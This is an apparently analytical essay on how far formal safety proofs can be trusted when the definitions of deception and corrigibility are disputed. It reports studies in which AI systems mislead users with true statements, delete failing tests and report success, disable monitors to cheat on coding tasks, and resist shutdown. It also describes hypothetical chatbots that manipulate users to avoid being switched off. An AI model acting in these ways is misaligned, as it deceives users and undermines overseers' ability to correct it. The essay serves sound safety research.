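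The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. An experimenter typically asks a question in a neutral setting, asks again in a setting that encourages lying, and labels the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and they found this very hard to stop. But when the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", the model went back to saying it was Gemini once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first instruction changed the model's belief about itself, so its false answers were honest.

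A label can also be wrong because the test checks only one proposition. In another MASK example, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents. The assistant admits that they do, but invents the reassuring detail that the rodents are nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK marks the answer as honest because it checks only the statement about whether the staff know. The war game with the campfires has the same gap, but here the gap is in the test cases.

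How much these difficulties matter depends on the definition. If it is based on effects, the reviewer can ask customers whether they think they have flood cover and compare their answers with their policies. She doesn't need to know whether the assistant planned to mislead them. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because a system that plans might also behave well whenever someone tests it. Asking customers during a trial won't reassure a reviewer who fears this.

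### Workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and think none is enough alone. One is to look for statements the model believes to be false and ignore its intentions. Its supporters argue that researchers can measure a model's beliefs quite well for many factual statements. Both the contest and Hopkins and colleagues used labels of this kind. But when Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about 25% changed. In the category where models judge statements presented as their own, 46% were unstable. The approach also can't help with the flood answer, because the assistant believes what it says.

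The model's written reasoning is another source of labels. If the model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is usually clear. But a definition tested only on such cases may catch only deceivers that write down their plans, and future models may not do so. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses written reasoning more carefully. It restarts four models 50 times from each sentence of their reasoning and looks for the sentence after which they become much more likely to deceive. Its five environments include misleading advice and selective concealment, which are closer to the flood answer than plain lies are. Five crowdworkers checked the label on each of 200 examples, but their agreement can't show whether a model was playing a part.

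Researchers can also try to plant a belief by training a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true, then train the model to lie about it. According to Smith and colleagues, a 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective made good use of such documents. But the method sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially an implausible one, so researchers still have to check that the model holds it. Asking the model won't help if it has also learned to hide the belief. It may be better to plant a belief that affects what the model does, which researchers can observe. In one experiment, a model acted on a belief about the user's gender that it had learned not to reveal.

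Deception in real work may avoid some of these problems, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. A coding agent that deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass is a stronger case than a chatbot in a story. But such cases have more possible explanations and are expensive to label. The speaker in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* estimates that closely checking one coding agent's transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars.

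The last option is to test on simple cases and hope that the results carry over. The detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained are evidence against this hope, though the team tried only one kind of training. More encouragingly, they also found that the large model Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, using simple prompts and no extra training. But a model that readily admits its lies probably isn't a strategic deceiver, as Smith and colleagues point out, so this result may be weak evidence about models that are.

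One reply to the role-play problem is that a language model may have no real character behind the part it plays, and if so, the important question is whether it would drop the part if the stakes became real. That seems to me the right question for safety, but it is hard to test without real stakes. The role-play problem also persists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that most studies of strategic deception still tell or strongly guide the model to deceive, and that none adequately separates strategic reasoning from learned patterns of chat.

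Smith and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labels. Two equally good AI players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The reviewer could test D this way by warning one player whenever the other's message violates it. If the warnings don't help, D is probably missing the deception that matters in that game. Even if they do, D may cover only the tactics of that game, so she would need to test it in several games.

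### Paying people to find a false pass

Known cases show how D handles deception that already exists. To learn how it handles systems selected to pass it, the reviewer has to create that selection pressure herself, for example by offering a prize for any system that meets D and misleads customers. The July contest offered $50,000 in prizes for detectors, but none for finding a deceiver that a detector missed.

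The reviewer should publish a rule for deciding who has won the prize before the search begins. Otherwise, every claim will end in an argument about the word "deception". The rule must not mention D. For the insurance assistant, it could require that at least 20 of 100 volunteers come away with a false belief about their cover.

The reviewer could also search by machine, by having another company train an assistant to mislead as many customers as possible while meeting D. This is the most expensive test because it requires training models and paying volunteers, but it comes closest to what happens when a developer optimises for sales. Two researchers at EleutherAI, with the help of coding agents, built and tested about 290 detector variants in roughly a month, which gives some idea of how much a small team can now try.

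A search may find no gap because the searchers were careless or unimaginative. The reviewer can measure how well they search by giving them ten other definitions with gaps she knows about. Suppose she first gives D a 50% chance of having a similar gap. If the searchers find nine of the ten known gaps but none in D, the chance falls to about 9%. If they find only three of the ten, it falls only to 41%. These figures assume that a gap in D would be as easy to find as the known ones. A bad definition can still pass if neither she nor the searchers have imagined its kind of gap, or if the searchers are all copies of one model with the same blind spots.

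### The definitions that the developer discarded

A record of earlier definitions shows the reviewer how many the developer tried before settling on the final one. This number matters because if ten definitions each miss 5% of deceivers independently, about 40% of deceivers pass at least one. For each attempt, the record should give the exact definition, the date, whether the proof succeeded, and who or what made the next change and why. If an AI prover proposes the definitions, software can log all of this automatically. This takes almost no effort as long as the logging starts before the work does.

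Discarded definitions are also useful as tests. Suppose an early draft required every answer to address the customer's question. The assistant failed this requirement in 212 of 5,000 trial conversations, and the developer dropped it because many of the 212 were harmless greetings. The reviewer can confirm that the change loosened the definition by using Lean to prove that the old definition implies the new one. She can then read the 212 conversations. If the assistant tends to avoid questions about floods, some of these conversations will contain the answer about burst pipes.

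A developer can get around this test by leaving attempts out of the record or by trying them in his head. He can also copy a published definition that others have already loosened to suit their own products, in which case his record would be accurate with only one entry.

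## Comparing the definition with its rivals

Two people who disagree about what a word means can still agree on a theorem about how their definitions relate. The insurance reviewer used a small theorem of this kind when Lean confirmed that the developer's discarded draft implied his final definition. Researchers have compared definitions of shutdown in much more depth, because they want AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Nate Soares and colleagues called such systems "corrigible" in 2015. By their account, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even when it creates other systems.

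Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, defined several properties close to this one and proved which of them imply which others.

### A chatbot that should switch off

Their main example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. Some users value the conversation and others don't. The chatbot can influence whether the user asks it to shut down, by steering the conversation. If she does ask, it can obey or open a new chat window and carry on. Let H = 0 mean that she asks for shutdown, and S = 0 that the chatbot and any agents it created have shut down. U is how good the outcome is for her, with 0 as neutral, and U with the subscript S = 0 is what she would get if the chatbot shut down. The definitions are:

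- An agent is obedient if a request would certainly shut it down: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Here "do" means that someone sets the request by hand, so the condition covers situations in which this user would never have asked.
- A user is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to do worse by letting the agent continue. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
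- An agent is cautious if shutting it down would leave the user no worse than neutral on average.
- An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, is cautious and ensures that the user is vigilant.
- An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever a vigilant user would have to ask, whether or not this user asks.
- An agent is non-obstructive, for a given set of changes in what the user wants and how she behaves, if after each change she still does at least as well as if it had shut down.

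Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves the user worse than neutral on average. Where continuing would be worse for her than shutdown, she asks and the agent obeys, so she gets the shutdown outcome. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good. Together with caution, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

Every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, so shutdown alignment is the weaker property. But a cautious agent that is only shutdown aligned comes with the same guarantee, and it doesn't need constant supervision. A developer might reasonably prefer to prove shutdown alignment, since it seems to give the user just as much.

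### Manipulate, then invert

Carey and Everitt compare two policies. Under one, the chatbot leaves the user alone and obeys her. Under the other, it manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she asks. In a simple example that fits their results, the conversation is worth 1 to her half the time and −1 the other half. Manipulation makes her ask for the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the manipulative chatbot shuts down exactly when that is better for her and is therefore shutdown aligned.

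Now she stops caring about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to obey her. Obedience is worth 1 to her and disobedience is worth −1. The manipulative chatbot disobeys every time.

| Policy | Average for a user who cares about the conversation | Average for a user who just wants obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and obey | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | 1/2 | −1 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 |

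Shutting down gives her 0 in the last column because she asks for it, and so wants it, half the time. The manipulative chatbot gives her −1, so she would be better off if it shut down. This proves that a shutdown aligned agent can still be obstructive.

The manipulative chatbot is a false pass if the reviewer cares that users stay in control, but not if she cares only that they get good outcomes by their present wishes. The theorem shows exactly how the two definitions differ, but which one to use depends on what she wants to protect.

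The strongest of these results is that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the user vigilant. Obedience is necessary because, if the agent would ignore a request in any situation, that one act of disobedience could harm some possible user so badly that her average outcome would be worse than under shutdown. Obedience has to be perfect because the argument relies on considering users with every possible set of wishes, however strange. A reviewer who only wants to protect ordinary users could accept imperfect obedience.

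### Repairs, and the harm they missed

Three older designs were meant to produce agents that accept shutdown, and Carey and Everitt found cases in which each fails by their definition.

Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward when someone asks it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the request. Until the request comes, the agent plans as if it never will. It may therefore create helper agents that nobody can switch off.

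Causal indifference fixes this by making the agent plan for both possible requests while ignoring its own influence on which one it gets, so an unstoppable helper would now count against it. But the agent still has no reason to keep the user well informed. In one example, both kinds of agent manipulate the user because doing so helps with their ordinary task. She sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she should, with a loss of 4, and her average result is −1/4. The agents do not intend to change her request, just as the player rewarded for defending in the war game may not have intended to mislead.

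Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes the user's utility the agent's goal, which the agent has to learn from her behaviour. This works only if the agent understands that behaviour. Suppose she wants one of three options, numbered 0 to 2, and the agent believes that manipulation makes her name the next number up. It manipulates her for a small gain and subtracts 1 from her answer to correct for this. If manipulation doesn't change her answers, the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. Her average utility is then −2/3, compared with 2/3 if the agent had left her alone and done as she said.

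The caution clause addresses another way for a chatbot to avoid shutdown. Suppose the chatbot persuades the user to keep the only copies of her family photographs in its memory. Losing them would lower her utility by 10, and each further month of conversation lowers it by 5. She is vigilant, and she rightly doesn't ask for shutdown, since −5 is better than −10. The chatbot would obey if she did ask. It is also non-obstructive, because she does better than she would if it shut down. Only the caution clause rules this chatbot out, because shutdown would leave her at −10.

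Even with all three conditions, the definition allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant user lets the agent continue. An insurance assistant could likewise mislead customers about floods, as long as its other help outweighed the harm to them on average. Carey and Everitt point out that their definition differs here from that of Soares and colleagues, which ruled out any attempt to manipulate. They based theirs on behaviour and results because that is easier to test.

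Carey and Everitt also acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the user's true utility. Their algorithm maximises any reward subject to their three conditions and is guaranteed to work whenever some policy meets them. But a developer would need to know U to run it, and if he knew U he could simply maximise that. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes about U. In practice he would have to approximate, for example by penalising irreversible actions or by having other AI systems debate the agent's plans. A proof about the approximation would then need its own adequacy premise.

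The obedience definition doesn't include U, but someone still has to define "shut down". Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other systems might achieve nothing.

### Corrigibility since 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores instead of a single overall goal. The scores are for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, and their weights ensure that the task never outweighs safety. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game meets the shutdown requirements, and gives bounds on failure for longer games and for scores the agent has learned imperfectly.

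Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An agent may wait for approval and then carry out a harmful plan that a careless person approved, while another may disable its off switch and do only good. To get from corrigibility to benefit, he assumes vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt's definition requires the agent to ensure that the user is vigilant, so Nayebi's assumption moves a difficult part of the problem from the agent to the human. The truthfulness score also has a gap. An agent gets full marks if every sentence is literally true, so the answer about burst pipes would too.

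*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigibility in terms of incentives. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every official attempt to change it never alters which actions are best. Hudson shows how to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. In his example, an agent heading for a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, unless it first takes a detour to push a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown and 7 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 9. Hudson scores each route as if the agent were going to refuse, then adds a small bonus, say 0.1, if it accepts. The direct route with acceptance now scores 10.1 and the detour at most 9.1, so the agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked, as people want.

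But suppose the button lies on the direct route. The agent then scores 10.1 whether or not it pushes the button. Hudson notes that his method doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates when doing so leaves the agent's score unchanged, and he recommends making sure that blocking always lowers the score. A proof that the goal is corrigible would still hold for an agent that pushed the button.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using only instructions in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and their context included the fact that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the corrigible one. With either goal, they tried to cheat about 90% of the time. This is consistent with the definition, which covers resistance to correction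 and leaves everything else to the original goal.

Other recent papers disagree about what the definition should require. Nayebi's list of requirements, like several others, says that an agent must not try to bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) goes further and makes shutdown the AI's goal, in the hope that an AI able to break out of its inner sandbox will shut itself down before it can do anything worse. Such a system would fail Nayebi's definition by design. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes "structural incorrigibility", in which an agent has changed itself so much that it can no longer learn from correction. That agent might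 still obey every shutdown request and so satisfy the shutdown definitions.

Thorstad also criticises a definition of usefulness. Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. They measure usefulness by comparing what an agent achieves with the best possible result for a life of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one, and picks the length by tossing a coin. Its usefulness is

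$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{100}{100} = 1$$

This is the maximum, although the agent collects 50.5 coins on average and could have collected 100 every time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "useful", but a reader who sees only the theorem might not realise this.

### Squeezing a concept between two definitions

Comparing definitions can sometimes do more than expose gaps. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the best-known method, the squeezing argument, to a 1967 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel. He wanted to show that the formal definition of a valid argument in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") matches the informal idea. The argument has three steps:

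1. If someone can derive a conclusion by the formal rules, the argument is valid in the informal sense, because each rule is obviously safe.
2. If an argument is valid in the informal sense, no mathematical structure makes its premises true and its conclusion false.
3. If no structure does that, someone can derive the conclusion by the formal rules. Kurt Gödel proved this in 1929.

Each of the three conditions implies the next, and the last implies the first, so the informal condition picks out the same arguments as the two formal ones.

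Only the third step is a theorem. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, stresses that the steps linking the informal concept to the formal conditions are not mathematical, and that people have to accept them on other grounds. Philosophers also dispute what the argument captures. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* argues that it doesn't single out one informal notion of validity. *Validity, the squeezing argument and alternative semantic systems* shows that one set of rules can match several non-equivalent accounts of meaning. This second objection would hardly matter to the insurance reviewer, who wants to know which assistants are safe and would accept a definition that identified them correctly, even if its reasons were mistaken.

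To squeeze non-deception, she would need two conditions. The first must be strict enough that everyone agrees any assistant that meets it is non-deceptive. She might try "no customer leaves with a false belief about anything the conversation touched on", but people who count withholding a truth as deception would want something stricter. The second must be loose enough that every non-deceptive assistant meets it, such as "the assistant never gets a customer to believe something by making a statement it believes is false".

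The flood answer meets the loose condition but fails the strict one. So does an honest mistake, as when the assistant repeats an error from an outdated brochure. The flood answer is deception and the mistake isn't, so she would have to tighten the loose condition and relax the strict one until both separated the two cases. That would require formal accounts of belief and intention, which the rival definitions of deception already disagree about.

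More generally, a squeeze that everyone accepts is possible only for a concept without disputed cases. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about whether a bluff at poker is deception. For everyone to accept that the strict condition guarantees non-deception, it must exclude the bluff, because some people think bluffing is deception. For everyone to accept that all non-deceptive behaviour meets the loose condition, that condition must include the bluff, because others think bluffing is not deception. The two conditions then differ on the bluff, so no theorem can prove them equivalent.

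The strict condition from the squeeze would be enough for the reviewer on its own, because her adequacy premise can be true even if D is much too strict.

### When independent definitions agree

In the 1930s, mathematicians defined "computable" in several ways. Alonzo Church used a calculus of functions, Kurt Gödel used systems of equations, and Alan Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The definitions look very different, but they turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Nobody has since found a function that a person could compute by following fixed steps but Turing's machine could not.

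This is strong evidence that the definitions capture something real. In *Squeezing arguments* (2010), the logician Peter Smith uses computability as his example of a concept that teachers introduce with rough explanations and a few examples, but that still seems to have a precise boundary. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), he argues that one can prove informally that the formal definition is right, though he admits that few people agree with him.

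Even for computability, agreement between definitions was not the only evidence that mattered. Gödel was unconvinced by Church's proposal and accepted the formal notion only after reading Turing, who had analysed what a person can compute with pencil and paper. Turing argued that his definition fits the concept itself, not just the other definitions.

Agreement between definitions is much weaker evidence when they have a common origin. Imagine four teams defining corrigibility, each with a 30% chance of overlooking a particular kind of manipulation. If they work independently, the chance that all four overlook it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If they all start from one published list that has a 30% chance of omitting it, the chance that all four overlook it could be as high as 30%. Carey and Everitt, Nayebi, Hudson and Thorstad all start from the list by Soares and colleagues, and Nayebi's proof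 of benefit uses a theorem by Carey and Everitt. Shared errors do happen, as when the SSH analyses of 2002 and 2016 both made the same false assumption about packet counters.

Definitions can also agree in a simple case but differ in others. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a model that includes an older one, the off-switch game, as a special case. The agent in the older game defers to a human because it is uncertain what the human wants, while the agent in the newer one defers because it has learned that deferring earns more reward. The two agents might behave alike until the rewards change.

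Researchers who hope to formalise agency often cite computability as a precedent. A commenter on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) replies that computation may be "sort of a one-off" in how well it formalises. This is only an anonymous outsider's opinion, but the precedent does reflect a selection effect, because people remember computability for its successful formalisation and nobody keeps a list of the concepts for which formalisation failed. Definitions of corrigibility still differ on whether an agent may seek its own shutdown.

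### Changing the word to fit the theorem

A good definition can depart from ordinary usage. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one "explication". He thought people should ask whether an explication is similar enough to the old concept, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to many general laws or theorems, and that it made no sense to ask whether it is true. "Fish", for example, once covered anything that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could say much more about the animals that remained.

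Carnap's standards suit science better than safety. Redefining "fish" to exclude whales harmed nobody, but if a developer's explication of "deceptive" excludes true but misleading answers, customers will keep getting them, and the reviewer may still read the word in its old sense. Fruitfulness is also a doubtful virtue here, since the definitions that yield proofs most easily are often the weakest. A reviewer could accept Carnap's approach if the developer lists every known case where the new definition differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

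Imre Lakatos showed how such departures happen when a counterexample threatens a theorem. His *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in the 1960s, is a classroom dialogue about a theorem on polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The theorem states that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a pupil presents a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil replies that this isn't a polyhedron and offers a new definition that excludes it. Lakatos called this "monster-barring".

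A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube. One can then limit the theorem to solids whose surfaces can be flattened in this way. The theorem covers less, but everyone can see what it covers, and "polyhedron" keeps its meaning.

A developer who sees the flood answer has the same choice. He can keep his theorem by calling the answer selective emphasis rather than deception, which is monster-barring. Or he can rename the theorem so that it claims only that the assistant never asserts a sentence to which it gives a probability below 0.9. The dated record of his definitions helps show whether he made the distinction before or after he saw the counterexample. Monster-barring makes fewer actions count as failures without changing the agents, whereas Carey and Everitt's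 caution clause made fewer agents pass.

### Naming the harm

Some disputes over what a word means may never end. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People use these words to praise things that have several parts, and reasonable people weigh the parts differently, so each side can give good arguments without settling the matter. "Deceptive" expresses blame instead of praise but is similar in other ways. One person gives most weight to the speaker's intention, another to the listener's false belief, and a third to what the listener was entitled to expect.

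Friedrich Waismann had described another problem in 1945, which he called open texture. Ordinary concepts have no rule for cases that nobody foresaw. People agree on what a cat is, for example, but haven't decided whether a creature that looks like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size is still one. Similarly, if the insurance assistant gives a clear answer to a customer's own AI agent, knowing that the agent will shorten it into something misleading, the ordinary concept of deception may not settle whether the assistant has deceived the customer. A definition that satisfied everyone last year may happen to settle it, even though nobody considered such a case when writing the definition.

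If the word "deception" is the problem, the reviewer can ask for a theorem that doesn't use it. She might instead name a specific harm, such as a customer asking whether an insurance policy covers an event and leaving with the false belief that it does. People who disagree about whether bluffing is deception can still agree that this is bad and on when it has happened. The argument for the disinterested predictor already has this form, since the predictor's designers choose the harmful event H. Carey and Everitt's definitions could have it too. If U measured only uninsured losses, the developer could estimate vigilance and caution without knowing everything the user values.

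Naming a behaviour also makes testing easier. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether AI agents stop when a trusted operator asks them to, by inserting the request into a recorded conversation. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse or ask to check the operator's signature. Testers can score that response without deciding whether the agent is corrigible, though they still face the much smaller question of whether postponing counts as a failure.

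The harm still has to be defined in terms of something that can be proved. No one can prove from the assistant's code what a customer will believe, but the developer could prove that whenever a customer asks about an excluded event, the answer opens with a plain statement that her policy doesn't cover it. Some customers may misread that statement, or a later sentence may undo it. This leaves a gap between the theorem and the harm, which the reviewer can measure by asking volunteers what they believe about their cover after reading the answers.

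A narrower claim also makes some evidence irrelevant. Thorstad asks only whether agents would shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which thirteen AI models worked through maths problems and learned that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad replies that the result shows little about catastrophes because no great harm was at stake. He is right, but for the same reason the experiment would have given little reassurance about catastrophes if all thirteen models had shut down, and nobody can stage a real catastrophe to test the claim directly.

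The greatest loss is generality. If the developer still selects the assistant for renewals, and the theorem rules out only false beliefs about what is covered, selection will favour an assistant that misleads customers about price increases or cancellation fees. The reviewer can add those harms to her list, but she has to think of them first, just as she had to think of the right proposition in the war game and the right goal for the mouse. People wanted a proof of non-deception partly because an honest assistant can be trusted with questions that nobody anticipated. If a customer asks whether she can cancel her separate flood insurance, the theorem doesn't apply to the answer, because she hasn't asked what her policy covers, yet she could still lose her house if the answer misleads her.

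## How much weight a proof deserves when its definition is disputed

Suppose the reviewer has run her tests and still thinks there is a one-in-five chance that some deceptive assistant could meet the developer's definition. The insurance company wants to know whether to use the developer's assistant, so she has to work out what that chance means for the risk to customers.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed how to adjust a scientific report's estimate of catastrophic risk for the chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

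The same calculation works for a safety proof. Let q be the probability that the adequacy premise is true. Let r₁ be the risk that the assistant deceives customers if the premise is true, and r₀ the risk if it is false. The total risk R is then

$$R = q\,r_1 + (1 - q)\,r_0$$

The reviewer is 80% confident in the premise. If it is true, a valid proof leaves almost no risk. If it is false, she thinks there is a 5% chance that this assistant deceives customers. The total risk is

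$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 1\%$$

A more rigorous proof would barely lower the risk. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that the proof contains an error despite passing Lean's check, and that the risk is again 5% if it does. The total is then 1.004%. Running more checkers might cut the chance of an error to one in a million, lowering the total to 1.000%. If she works on the definition instead and becomes 95% confident in it, the total falls to 0.25%.

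Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. They thought one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations was a reasonable guess, based partly on how often hospitals get doses wrong. At that rate, an argument with 30 steps would contain a mistake about 3% of the time. A proof assistant such as Lean nearly eliminates these mistakes, but it doesn't greatly improve the theory or the model.

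Doubt about an argument can lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it, but when an argument claims almost no risk, nearly any serious flaw means that the real risk is higher. The 80% and 5% are rough guesses, but they are enough to show that the definition matters far more than the checker. Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

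### Confidence in the definition

The reviewer can't keep her 80% if she already knows of a false pass, such as the flood answer for the definition with the 9/10 threshold. Then q is 0, and the total risk is the full 5%.

She may be able to save the premise by narrowing it. Ord and colleagues ask only that a theory be adequate for its purpose. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for tracking an asteroid but not for describing electrons in an atom. Similarly, the 9/10 definition might be adequate for an assistant that only tells customers when their next payment is due.

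Confidence in a disputed definition should come from attempts to break it. If a reader starts with 50% doubt, and searchers find nine of ten planted gaps but none in the definition itself, her doubt should fall to about 9%. Approval by experts is weaker evidence. Physicists ran a particle collider at Brookhaven for five years relying on a flawed safety report, which was based on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

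### Why selection raises the 5%

The 5% is the chance that this particular assistant deceives customers if the definition has a gap, so it depends on how the developer chose the assistant. In the selection calculation, the risk under a definition with a gap was 0.55% when the developer picked a passing assistant at random. It was 46% when he kept the one that sold best and false passes had an advantage of two standard deviations. A reviewer who learns that the developer selected for renewals should therefore raise her 5% to something closer to 50%.

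| Confidence in the definition | Total risk if nobody selected the assistant for sales (5%) | Total risk if the developer did (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the developer also tried several definitions until one allowed a proof, she should lower her confidence in the first column as well.

The reviewer can also start from the highest risk the company will accept and work out how confident she needs to be in the definition. If the limit is 0.5%, she needs 90% confidence for the unselected assistant and 99% for the selected one. The search for planted gaps could justify 90% confidence but not 99%.

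Ord and colleagues applied this method to the Large Hadron Collider. They assumed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified such a low figure. A proof of non-deception is in a worse position when the stakes are that high. If the acceptable risk of disaster is one in a million, even a reviewer who is 99% sure that the definition is right needs the chance of disaster given a gap to be below one in 10,000.

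### Two proofs under two definitions

Suppose the developer offers a second proof under a different definition, and the reviewer gives each definition a 20% chance of being inadequate. If those chances are independent, there is a 4% chance that both definitions are inadequate (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), and the risk from an unselected assistant falls from 1% to 0.2%.

But suppose there is a 15% chance that the definitions share a blind spot, such as true sentences that mislead. To keep each definition's total at 20%, each must have about a 5.9% chance of a separate gap when there is no shared one. The chance that both are inadequate is then

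$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.059^2 \approx 0.153$$

and the risk is about 0.76%. A hundred more definitions with the same possible blind spot couldn't bring it below 0.75%.

These figures are slightly pessimistic, because two inadequate definitions may have different gaps. In the war game, the version of S that receives a payment for defending passes the causal-game check, but a measure of what T believes can still detect it. If the gaps don't overlap, no system can get past both definitions. But a developer who selects for systems that pass both will tend to find any overlap that exists.

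Engineers studied this problem long before anyone tried to prove that an AI system was honest. In 2003, software reliability researchers Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood analysed safety arguments with several "legs", such as one based on testing and another on verification. Littlewood and David Wright continued this work in 2007. In one plausible example, adding a second leg cut the remaining doubt by two thirds. In others, it lowered overall confidence even though its evidence was entirely supportive.

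This can happen with definitions too. Weak definitions are easier to prove things about, so suppose the developer had a 95% chance of completing the second proof if the second definition is inadequate, but only 40% if it is adequate. His success is then some evidence that the definition is weak. With the shared blind spot, the chance that both definitions are inadequate rises from 15.3% to about 28%:

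$$\frac{0.153 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.285$$

The risk is now about 1.4%, up from the 1% she started with. If the definitions were independent, the same calculation would give about 0.4%, so the second proof would still help.

The legs therefore need to rest on different assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole, in which each argument covers the case where the previous one fails. The first argument is that such black holes would decay. The second is that if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and collisions in space would already have produced charged ones that got stuck in stars or planets. The third is that even if they could lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that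 astronomers can still see. For the insurance assistant, a trial that asks volunteers what they believe about their cover would probably help more than adding a third formal definition.

### The probability of perfection

Some software, such as the code that shuts down a nuclear reactor, must fail so rarely that no practical amount of testing could confirm its reliability. In 2012 Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analysed the alternative of estimating the probability that a program is perfect, meaning it will never fail in use.

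Whether a program is perfect is a fixed fact about it, and this makes a useful multiplication possible. Suppose a clerk reads every answer before it goes out and misses one misleading answer in 100. A simple filter also checks each answer and comes with a proof, but has a 20% chance of being imperfect because of a gap in its definition. The clerk's misses vary from answer to answer, while the filter's perfection doesn't. The chance that a given misleading answer gets past both is therefore at most

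$$0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.2\%$$

This is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect filter misses everything the clerk misses.

The multiplication is valid if the reviewer knows both numbers. In practice she only has beliefs about them, and one mistake could make both beliefs wrong. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that both safeguards are useless for a common reason. Let p_A be the clerk's miss rate and p_B the filter's chance of being imperfect when there is no such common reason. The limit becomes

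$$C + (1 - C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

If the developer trained the clerk to apply the filter's definition, C might be 0.15, and the limit would rise from 0.2% to just over 15%. She should therefore prefer a clerk who has never seen the definition.

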